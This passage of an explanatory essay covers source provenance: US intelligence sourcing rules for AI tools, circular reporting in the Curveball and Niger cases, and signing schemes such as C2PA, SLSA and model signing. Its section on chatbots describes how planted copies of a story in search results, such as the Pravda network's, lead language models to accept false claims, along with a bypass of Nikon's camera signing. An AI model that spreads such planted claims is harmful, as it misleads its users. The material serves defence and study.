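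The 2017 version did not mention AI. According to Pangea Research, the new version requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust its output. A language model's output can depend on the version, the prompt and any standing instructions. The output of a program that finds objects in satellite images depends on its training data, its accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. If the analyst lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, the program may count more tanks in the same photograph.

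Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by an open-source intelligence company, reproduces a sample descriptor from the standard for a text-generating tool. The descriptor names the platform and gives the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader can learn from the prompt why the choice of sources might be narrow, for example, but not whether the tool found the cited articles, whether they exist or whether they support the text, and models can get each of these wrong.

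Pangea Research compares the tool to a human source, with its training data corresponding to the source's access and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The comparison works fairly well for the object-finding program, because that program produces new information (a count of tanks) and testers can measure its error rate on photographs where they know the answer. It is weaker for a language model that summarises reports, because the model has no first-hand access to the events and its accuracy on one set of summaries may not carry over to the next. ICD 206's rule about the most original source is a better guide here, so the analyst should find the report behind the summary and cite it for the fact, then cite the model for the summary.

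ICS 206-01 also has an explicit rule for data providers that are not the original source, such as companies that collect data from elsewhere, add to it and resell it. According to Pangea Research, the citation should include who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and any enrichments or changes. Suppose a credit-risk service sends the accounts agent a report that the supplier is insolvent, with a risk score of 92. If the service took the story from the trade newsletter, the citation should name the newsletter as the origin, the service as the host, and the score as the service's own addition, so that the agent can weigh the story and the score separately.

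Analysts can follow this rule only as far as the provider lets them. If a commercial platform does not disclose where its data comes from, as some do not, an honest citation can record only that the origin is unknown. Recording this is still useful, much as it is useful in the Admiralty Code to distinguish a source whose reliability cannot be judged (F) from one that is usually reliable (B). However, it also lets the most opaque providers supply the shortest provenance record.

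The amount of sourcing required depends on the product. A full assessment needs citations and descriptors, a daily news digest needs to identify where each item came from, and an internal database needs only good metadata. This keeps the effort of sourcing in proportion to how readers are likely to use the product. Analysts should also cite the most stable location they can find, usually the original repository rather than a copy or a social media link.

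### Provenance for the AI systems themselves

ICD 505 covers the models that agencies build, buy or use. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the text as amended to reflect the new president's orders on diversity programmes. The amendment did not change the rules on provenance, model registration or classification.

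The directive appears to remain in force. ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included it in April 2026 under a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction", and ODNI still listed it in July. That month the Federation of American Scientists marked two directives on diversity and gender identity as withdrawn in January 2025, but not this one. The directive may well change soon. The law requires the Director to review or revise the agencies' AI policies every year, according to the copy of the statute on congress.wiki, and *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (Defense One, 2026) reports that ODNI is developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption.

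ICD 505 requires agencies to track and monitor an AI system's provenance throughout its life. Agencies must document and register each of their models in a central registry designated by the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who decides what an entry contains. A separate provision calls for minimum standards for documenting training data, including synthetic data. The directive does not specify a technical method, so an entry could range from a signed record of every training run to a form filled in from memory. These would give very different levels of protection against a model that an intruder had altered.

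ODNI also requires agencies to maintain traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies should tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security prevents it. Where relevant, agencies must design their systems so that staff can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206, and staff remain accountable for the analysis.

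How easily information can be traced to its source depends on how it reached the model. If software retrieves six reports and gives them to the model with the question, it can log all six and attach their identifiers to the answer. The log shows which reports the model was given, and a reader can open them, but it doesn't show which ones the answer drew on. Information the model learned in training is much harder to trace, because training spreads the influence of millions of documents across the same numerical parameters.

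The classification rule handles that difficulty by assuming the worst. An agency first decides whether a model has a reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data to which it has been exposed. If it does, the default for everything it produces is

*classification of the output* = the highest classification of any data the model has seen,

together with the most restrictive handling markings on any of that data. If the model has no such potential, its output gets the same classification as comparable work done without AI.

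Suppose an agency trains a model on 10,000 unclassified reports and one Top Secret report, and finds that the model can repeat passages from its training data. Even a summary of tomorrow's weather from that model is Top Secret by default. The directive allows staff to mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance supports it. But someone must then be sure that the output contains nothing from the Top Secret report, and the default exists because this is hard to trace.

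The rule resembles Biba's low-water-mark policy, applied to secrecy instead of integrity. But ICD 505 has no similar rule that lowers trust in the output if the model's data included hoaxes or hostile propaganda, so a Top Secret marking indicates what the text might expose, not how reliable it is.

ICD 505 also has a large exemption. Only its provision on managing risk applies to AI that is free to the public, that agencies use on the same terms as everyone else, and that no agency has modified. Its rules on registration and on tracing inputs to outputs therefore do not cover an analyst who lawfully uses a free chatbot for background research. The citation rules of ICS 206-01 would still apply if the chatbot's answer went into a finished product, so traceability for these tools depends on what the analyst chooses to save and write down.

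### What following the rules proves

An analyst could cite the Norland tender correctly and still be wrong about the submarines. The port authority might have published the tender to mislead foreign navies, or the analyst might have ignored a new cargo terminal. The sourcing rules require analysts to disclose what they relied on and leave them to work out what is true. The eighth standard in ICD 203 goes further and requires analysts to make the most accurate judgments they can from the available information. It also warns them against avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong. An evaluator can check the endnotes the week the product appears but will have to wait until 2027 to learn whether any submarines came.

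ODNI requires every agency to review its products using the ICD 203 standards as the core criteria. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who apply these criteria agree with one another. Several raters scored the same reports with a guide drawn from ICD 203, and scores averaged over a group were more reliable than a single rater's.

Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, with the rest coming from differences between raters and from chance. If one rater's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

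*R* = *k · r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*).

If *r* is 0.4, an invented value, the average rating has a reliability of about 0.67 with three raters and about 0.91 with fifteen. Averaging removes individual differences between raters, but not a mistake they all share. If every rater is impressed by long endnotes, fifteen raters will agree closely and reward the wrong reports. The experiment therefore supports using panels to judge compliance, but it did not establish that high-scoring reports are more often right. That would require comparing scores with outcomes.

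A commentary in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft could turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and argues that its standards date from a time when information was scarce and secret. By 2023 the US agency that analyses satellite images was taking in 70,000 new data points a second. Nobody could write a descriptor for each, but ICD 206 requires citations only for what a judgment depends on, so the number of endnotes need not grow with the volume of data. Traceability is harder when a program reduces a billion data points to one trend line, because the analyst can cite the dataset and the program and still have no practical way to inspect what the program did with most of the points.

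Citations can improve a product even if most readers ignore them. Suppose 50 people receive an assessment, each independently has a 2% chance of opening a particular source, and anyone who opens it will notice that it doesn't support the text. The chance that at least one of them catches the error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If an AI agent writes a separate report for each user, each report has only one reader, and the chance that anyone catches such an error falls to 2%. Somebody therefore has to check the sources routinely before these reports go out.

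## Independence: when several reports share one origin

Suppose a second newsletter reports that the accounts agent's supplier has gone into administration. This report adds to the agent's evidence if the newsletter's editor heard the news from a creditor, but not if he copied it from the first newsletter.

Two sources are independent, in the sense that matters for weighing reports, if nothing links what they send except the event itself. Given that the supplier has failed, a story in one newsletter should not change the chance of a story in the other:

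*P(second report | first report, event) = P(second report | event)*

The same must hold if the supplier has not failed. Independent newsletters will still often agree, because both have reason to report a real insolvency, so agreement doesn't prove copying. They are not independent if they have some other reason to agree, such as a shared informant or a misprint in a court list that both editors read.

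Circular reporting happens when one claim reaches a reader by several routes and the reader mistakes the repetition for confirmation. Sometimes a newsletter publishes a story, a second newsletter repeats it, and the first then cites the second as support.

In the earlier example, the agent began with a probability of 0.2, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 8 raised it to 0.67. A second, independent newsletter of the same quality multiplies the odds by 8 again, from 2:1 to 16:1, which is a probability of about 0.94. A newsletter that copies the first prints whatever the first does, whether or not it is true, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.67. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second editor copied, it should expect the second story 90% of the time if the supplier has failed and 55% of the time if it hasn't, which gives a ratio of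 about 1.6 and a probability of 0.77.

An agent that counts copies of a report as separate sources can become confident in a claim even when the original source is very poor. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should raise the agent's probability for the claim from 0.2 to 0.23, but an agent that mistakes twenty copies of it for twenty independent sources will raise it to 0.91.

### Curveball

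In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The claim depended mainly on one Iraqi, codenamed Curveball. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush set up to examine the failure, described the case in 2005 without naming the foreign service involved or some of the officers. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) supplies many of the names from memoirs and declassified papers.

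Curveball, whom CBS News identified as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. The BND would not let American officers question him and claimed he refused to speak to them. It sent its debriefings of him to Defense HUMINT, the human-intelligence branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. He spoke in English and Arabic, and translators put his words into German and then into English.

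The commission expected a service to confirm that a source has the access he claims, test his reliability and motives, and make sure no hostile service controls him. Defense HUMINT attempted none of this. Its officials saw themselves as a conduit and held that if analysts found the information credible, the source was valid. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. It was both, and American contractors who reproduced his design found that it worked, but that didn't prove that anyone in Iraq had built one. In terms of the Admiralty Code, officials had inferred the letter, which rates the source's reliability, from the number, which rates the information's credibility. The estimate then called him a defector "deemed credible", which apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible.

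Warnings began within months.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The only American to meet him before the war noticed an apparent hangover and excellent English, though the BND had said he spoke none | The visitor told CIA officials informally; a written version reached supervisors on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The BND called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA weapons analysts learned of this, but analysts at other agencies did not |
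| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he described for the trailers | Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary deception |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service thought much of his reporting true but some of his behaviour typical of fabricators | Analysts kept their confidence in him |
| Autumn 2002 | Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European chief, says a BND representative told him privately that Curveball might be a fabricator | The CIA's two most senior officials deny hearing of it then, and the representative later denied using the word |
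| December 2002 | Drumheller's subordinate Margaret Henoch argued that nobody had vetted him | The analysts' view prevailed |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND could not verify his claims | Secretary of State Colin Powell used them at the United Nations nine days later |

Powell told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account. The estimate had also attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources, but the three informants besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. One was another asylum seeker, who recanted in October 2003. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, had introduced the second. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that this second informant was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The commission's public account contains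 little about the third. The reporting therefore consisted of about 100 reports from Curveball, whom the CIA had never questioned, and three others, one of them from a known fabricator. Drumheller told the commission that he could not imagine that Curveball was "it" and had assumed there was other reporting behind the judgment.

Nobody has shown that the other three copied Curveball, and the CIA's later investigations found no sign that the exile group had directed him. The four accounts could still have agreed without being true. Informants who want asylum or an invasion have similar reasons to tell similar stories, so their false reports are more likely to match even if they never meet. Henoch argued that some of the other corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned some of the other details from public sources.

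After the invasion the reasoning did become circular. A CIA assessment in May 2003 presented two captured trailers as probable weapons plants, and Curveball identified parts in photographs of them that resembled those he had described. His story seemed to explain the trailers, which in turn seemed to support it. Post-war inspectors concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at the time of the alleged 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. The agencies recalled his reports.

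According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the commission found that Curveball had also affected assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. The commission did not interview him. In a later Los Angeles Times investigation, his German handlers described his information as mostly second-hand and insisted they had made clear that they could not verify it.

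### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign service gave the CIA three reports on a supposed sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq. One supposedly contained the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons, and it fitted earlier reporting that an Iraqi ambassador had planned to visit Niger in 1999. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about the deal, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon expressed serious doubts about them. CIA officers who received the papers kept no copies, and the agency's weapons analysts didn't obtain any for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

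The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it saw them. They had forged signatures, wrong titles and an out-of-date legal reference. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and anyone could have found that mistake in October by checking a calendar.

Checking the papers would have shown that the agreement was fake, but not which other reports relied on it. The CIA would still have had three intelligence reports from a friendly service, with no visible link to a journalist's bundle in Rome. Checking the reporting chain, by asking the foreign service what its reports were based on, would have shown that the reports and the bundle came from the same material and counted as one item. But that check alone would not have shown that the material was forged, and even one contract would have been very strong evidence if it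 were genuine. The CIA needed both findings before it could recall the three reports in April 2003.

Other evidence was harder to classify. A former prime minister of Niger said he knew of no contract, but he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and took its interest in trade to mean uranium. His account came from a different source, but it supported the claim that Iraq had approached Niger about uranium rather than the claim that Niger had sold it any. The president repeated the British claim without naming the source behind it, so listeners couldn't tell whether it added independent evidence.

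After these failures, the commission complained that the agencies had no electronic way to trace which finished products relied on which reports. ODNI's later sourcing rules address part of that problem.

### When a model reads the same story ten times

When a user asks a search-backed chatbot about the news, software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input, a process called retrieval. If ten sites carry the same story, the input contains ten passages telling it. An attacker who can put pages where the search will find them can therefore influence the answer without changing the model. The same attack works on a firm's internal document store if outsiders can add files to it.

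A few planted texts can be enough to make a language model accept a false claim. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models accepted false claims in news reports. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted none of the claims after one report but 71% after three copies from three outlets. Phi4's acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama's acceptance stayed at zero, so it was responding to the variety of outlet names. The experimenters gave the copies directly to the models, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them into the search results.

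Telling the models about the copying did not reliably help. Given a note saying that the three reports had one source, a model should have treated them like a single report. Llama still accepted 74% of the claims and phi4 82%. Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, but with the note it accepted none and also rejected true claims about invented people. It treated the note as a warning that the story was false. A table listing each report's outlet and original wire story lowered Llama's acceptance to 42% but, like the note, had no effect on phi4.

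Repetition can also outweigh a preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that normally preferred a government source to a social media account switched when the account's table appeared twice, both times from that same account. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the effect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's errors more often when the errors match answers they already consider likely. Curveball's story likewise fitted what analysts already believed about Iraq.

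### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to fill the web with copies is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the operation in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the misinformation tracker NewsGuard as counting 150 sites in the network, which produce nothing original. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

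In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, disputes that figure. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Separately, 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support a false claim. The audit criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it.

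All 34 citations came from ten narrowly worded questions, five of them NewsGuard's own. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers and no Pravda links. The audit attributes the citations to "data voids", topics that reputable outlets barely cover, so a search finds only poor sources. That's a good reason not to apply NewsGuard's 33% to ordinary questions about the war. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a network that publishes on everything will already have pages on those topics, and the audit acknowledges that people can create voids artificially. In a void, one page may be enough to get cited. Mass copying then matters because it puts a page on every obscure topic, which can work even if the model doesn't mistake the copies for agreement.

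Later studies also found rates that depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as a failure:

- Briefly's *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda* summarises a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in which almost a fifth of answers to 300 questions about the invasion of Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. Some of the questions were deliberately biased or malicious.
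- American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* applied an ISD rate of about 18% to estimates of chatbot use and arrived at 504,060 Russian-influenced answers a month in the European Union. The project calls this conservative, since it assumes one visit per person per month. But if the 18% comes from that same test, it may be too high for the questions people ordinarily ask.
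- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported or amplified them and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). OpenAI replied that its model in the test was no longer in use, as Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* reported.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented 48% of the claims it repeated as true, and Claude 28%.

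One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer, Mistral simply said yes. Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry. Claude had traced the reports to their origin and counted them as one source, which is what the agent should do with its two newsletters. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer to the same question over eight attempts, so one good answer is little evidence that the next will be good.

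Counting links to Pravda sites misses claims that have been repeated on more reputable sites. ISD found 919 sites that linked to the network in the year to July 2025, 303 of them in English. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) examined one page from each English-language site and found that 81% treated the Pravda article as credible, including pages at The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources. A chatbot that cites one of these pages is citing a respectable source, but the claim may have started on an anonymous Telegram channel.

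GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites in Claude's searches. With the block, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference). The claims may have come back through unlisted sites, though this can't be confirmed from GDI's numbers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that blocking at the search stage does nothing about copies that a model absorbed in training.

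### What records can expose

If every report includes a record of its origin, ordinary software can group the reports by origin before the model reads them. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes systems that keep one report from each group. This is safer than giving a model all the copies with a note, given how Llama and Gemini Pro responded to such a note. The software also has to verify the record, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing authenticates the claim.

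Without a record, the text may still show signs of copying. Matching hashes reveal exact copies, and long shared phrases reveal lightly edited ones. Shared mistakes are especially useful. Suppose one writer in a thousand would call 7 July 2000 a Wednesday. Two independent writers would both make that mistake about one time in a million, but a writer and a copyist would both make it one time in a thousand. Finding it in both texts multiplies the odds of copying by 1,000. Translation errors can also be used this way. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* mentions them among the faults that the German broadcaster NDR found on the network's German site.

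A careful copier, or a language model told to rewrite the story, can remove all of these traces. A recorded link can prove that two reports share an origin, but they may share one even if no link was recorded. The NATO scale's top credibility grade requires that the confirming report *certainly* come from a different source, which most records cannot establish.

The agent can still allow for copying it can't see. Suppose it checks several newsletters, each as reliable as the first, and all of them report the insolvency. It assumes a 10% chance that they all used one source, and otherwise treats them as independent. With three newsletters, the probability that the supplier has failed is about 0.93. With twenty, it falls to about 0.69, because twenty independent newsletters that each miss a fifth of real failures would almost never all report the same one. Their agreement therefore points to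 copying, which makes the twenty reports only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Asking more models to assess the stories helps less than it seems to. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine models from seven families provided about two independent votes' worth of information, because they tended to make the same errors. The agent would do better to look for evidence that could not have come through the newsletters, such as the court's entry in the insolvency register.

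## Authenticity: signed records for documents, datasets and models

An accounts agent that looks up its supplier in the insolvency register has to know that the page came from the court and that nobody changed it on the way. Camera makers, software publishers and AI companies deal with the same problem by sending a signed record with the item.

### One mechanism for many kinds of file

The publisher makes the record in four steps:

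1. List the parts of the item, such as the image data in a photograph or the files in a model.
2. Hash each part. Engineers call the resulting list of names and hashes a manifest.
3. Add a statement of how the item came about, for example which camera took the picture or which source code went into the program.
4. Sign the manifest and the statement together.

If *M* is the manifest, with a hash *hᵢ* for each part, and *T* is the statement, the signature is

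*σ* = Sign(private key, *M* and *T*).

The receiver then accepts the item only if

- *σ* matches *M* and *T* under the signer's public key;
- the hash of each part received equals *hᵢ*, with no parts missing or added;
- the receiver's own policy allows this signer to vouch for this kind of item.

Each condition stops a different attack. If a thief changes the account number on the supplier's signed invoice, the hash no longer matches. If he corrects the hash in the manifest, the signature fails. If he signs the new manifest with his own key, both checks pass and only the policy stops him. He can also delete the record altogether, so the policy needs a rule for unsigned items, because signing protects a firm very little if it still pays unsigned invoices as before.

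The signature also covers *T*, so nobody can change the account of how the item was made without invalidating the signature. But the receiver still has to trust the signer that the account is true, because no calculation on an image file can prove that a camera photographed the scene.

### A photograph from capture to display

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard of this kind for images, video and sound. Its record is publicly called a Content Credential. For example, a newspaper photographer might take a picture of the supplier's locked factory gates with a camera that supports the standard.

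When it takes a picture, the camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture such as the time, the place, the device and its settings. One assertion contains a hash of the image data. The camera then writes a claim that lists the hashes of the assertions, and signs the claim with a key it holds. In its technical specification, C2PA uses "manifest" to mean the assertions, claim and signature together, not just a list of files.

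Next, an editor crops the picture and brightens it. After either change, the picture would no longer match the camera's hash, so on export the editing program creates a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and a reference to the original picture as an ingredient. The camera's manifest stays in the file. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends adding manifests only at significant events such as creation and export, because signing takes work and a long chain is harder to validate. Readers who have only the cropped version can't recompute the full frame's hash, so they rely on the editing program's signature for the link between the two.

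When a website displays the picture, the website's software checks the latest hash, the signatures and the signers' certificates, and can then show the reader who signed and what they recorded. The standard bases trust on the signer's identity and does not require the software to judge whether the gates belong to the right company.

Signing some assertions can make them seem more reliable than they are. Canon, which began offering a C2PA service to news organisations in May 2026, warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong. Its service adds a timestamp from an outside authority, but that shows only that the signed record existed by a certain time. Canon also reports that Reuters tested two of its cameras and found that they produced authenticated provenance data reliably. Reuters was testing whether the feature worked in normal use, so the result doesn't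 show whether it would withstand someone trying to cheat it.

### When the credential disappears

The manifest is normally stored inside the image file and is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and so does any website that compresses uploaded pictures and discards the extra data. The picture then looks the same as one that never had a credential.

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures carry credentials. Suppose, hypothetically, that no fake picture carries a valid credential and that 5% of genuine news pictures still have one when they reach the reader. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, in favour of a fake, which is hardly any evidence. If 95% of genuine pictures arrived with credentials, the ratio would be 20. Every platform that strips credentials therefore makes it harder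 to draw conclusions from their absence on pictures elsewhere.

One repair is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online store and locate it from the picture itself, using an invisible watermark or a perceptual fingerprint, a short code computed from how the image looks. The standard calls this link a soft binding and an exact hash a hard binding. According to imgkey's explainer *C2PA manifest structure*, a validator uses whichever binding is still intact, but the two don't prove the same thing. A fingerprint that survives compression can also survive a small, important edit, such as a changed date on the notice at the gates. A soft binding is therefore useful for finding the original record, but a person or a program still has to compare the pictures.

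### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, and Nikon (2025) presented the feature as a way to increase the credibility of images. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he put a raw image from a camera without C2PA signing on a memory card and moved the card to the certified Z6 III. He then used the multiple-exposure mode to lay a new shot over the image, leaving the lens cap on so that the new shot was black and only the old picture remained. The camera signed the result, and the signed image passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes C2PA.

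Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He encoded the picture in Nikon's raw format, so the camera signed an exact digital copy of it rather than a photograph of a screen.

The camera's key had signed the file and the hash was correct. He had not broken any cryptography or stolen a key. But the statement that the camera had captured the scene was false, because the software had attached that statement to material from the memory card.

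Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. In its email to users, which Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces, Nikon said it had confirmed the fault on 4 September. It told even honest photographers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". With trusted timestamps, a validator can usually accept signatures that a camera made before its certificate was revoked. Timestamps couldn't help here because the flaw had existed since the launch, so no date separated safe signatures from unsafe ones.

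Revoking the certificates did not fully solve the problem. A camera with a certificate already installed could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. More seriously, a revocation takes effect only if the receiver's software checks for it, and the common validation tools did not check unless the user changed a setting. Horshack's pictures correctly failed when he forced the check but still passed without it, and heise's *Photo news* notes that other verification sites also kept accepting them. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check the default.

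### What the law now requires

The European Union and California both have provenance requirements in force, mainly to mark what AI systems produce. This is nearly the opposite of a camera credential, which records that an image came from a camera.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and professional users must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text. The only delay gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*. Standard editing help that doesn't substantially change the meaning, such as translation or colour correction, is exempt from the marking duty, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of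 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not prescribe C2PA or any other technology. In *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission announced a voluntary code with practical steps. The code had about 190 signatories by the end of July, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026). Google signed but warned that overlapping labels and notices could confuse people.

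California's AI Transparency Act became operative in August, on the same day as Article 50. It initially covered only providers with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that SB 1000, an amendment the governor signed on 30 September, removed that threshold. Providers must now embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool that reads it. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

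| Where | Who | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative systems | Mark text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect their origin | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for existing systems |
| EU | Professional users | Label deepfakes, and AI text on public matters that no person has substantively reviewed | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Providers of generative systems open to the public | Embed the disclosure and offer a tool that verifies it | 30 September 2026, in the present form |
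| California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Sites that offer generative systems for download | Not knowingly offer one that omits the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras and recorders | Enable provenance disclosures by default | 1 January 2028 |

Under the platform duty, a large platform may not knowingly strip provenance data or digital signatures, to the extent technically feasible, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The details may change, because legislators spent part of 2026 on a further bill, AB 2713, about how users inspect the data. The download duty applies to sites that host model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, as Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out when the bill passed. That can keep a non-compliant image generator off a large site,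 but a person who runs a model at home can often remove the code that adds the mark.

These laws would do little to help the accounts agent. California's act does not cover text, so it requires no disclosure on a forged invoice made up of words and figures. The European duty covers text, but plain text has nowhere to carry a hidden record, and a fraudster has no reason to comply. The agent would therefore be wrong to take a missing AI mark as evidence that a person wrote the invoice.

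### Build records and signatures for software

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a specification for recording how a program was built. A SLSA provenance record gives the hash of the finished program, the service that built it, the source code it was built from and the build settings.

The levels describe how hard the record would be to fake. At build level 1, the publisher supplies a record, which may be unsigned. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps. A developer with a compromised laptop then can't pass off a program built on it as the official build. An intruder inside the build service might still be able to, so such a record would have helped against the SolarWinds hackers only if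 they hadn't reached the system that generated it.

Publishers also have to protect their private keys. A long-lived key can be stolen at any point while it is in use, and many small projects have nowhere safe to store one. Sigstore, a free public service, largely removes the need to keep one. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The signer's software uses the key once and discards it, and Sigstore records the signing event in a public log that nobody can edit undetected.

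The account then becomes a target, because an attacker who gets into it can sign as its owner. Doing so leaves an entry in the log, so the documentation for OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise. If nobody watches, the entry is useful only for investigating the misuse afterwards.

### Verifying a downloaded model

Models need a little more than this because they come as collections of files, including the weights (which may fill dozens of large files), settings and the table that turns text into tokens. Swapping a small settings file can change what the model does without touching the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool that signs the whole collection at once. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), it handles any format and size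 and works with Sigstore, self-signed certificates or an ordinary pair of keys. In June 2025 the foundation followed it with a written specification, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a model's manifest has one entry per file, giving its path and hash.

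If the receipt-sorting model the IT department recommended were one of IBM's Granite models, the firm could check it with the commands in IBM's *Signature verification*, as follows.

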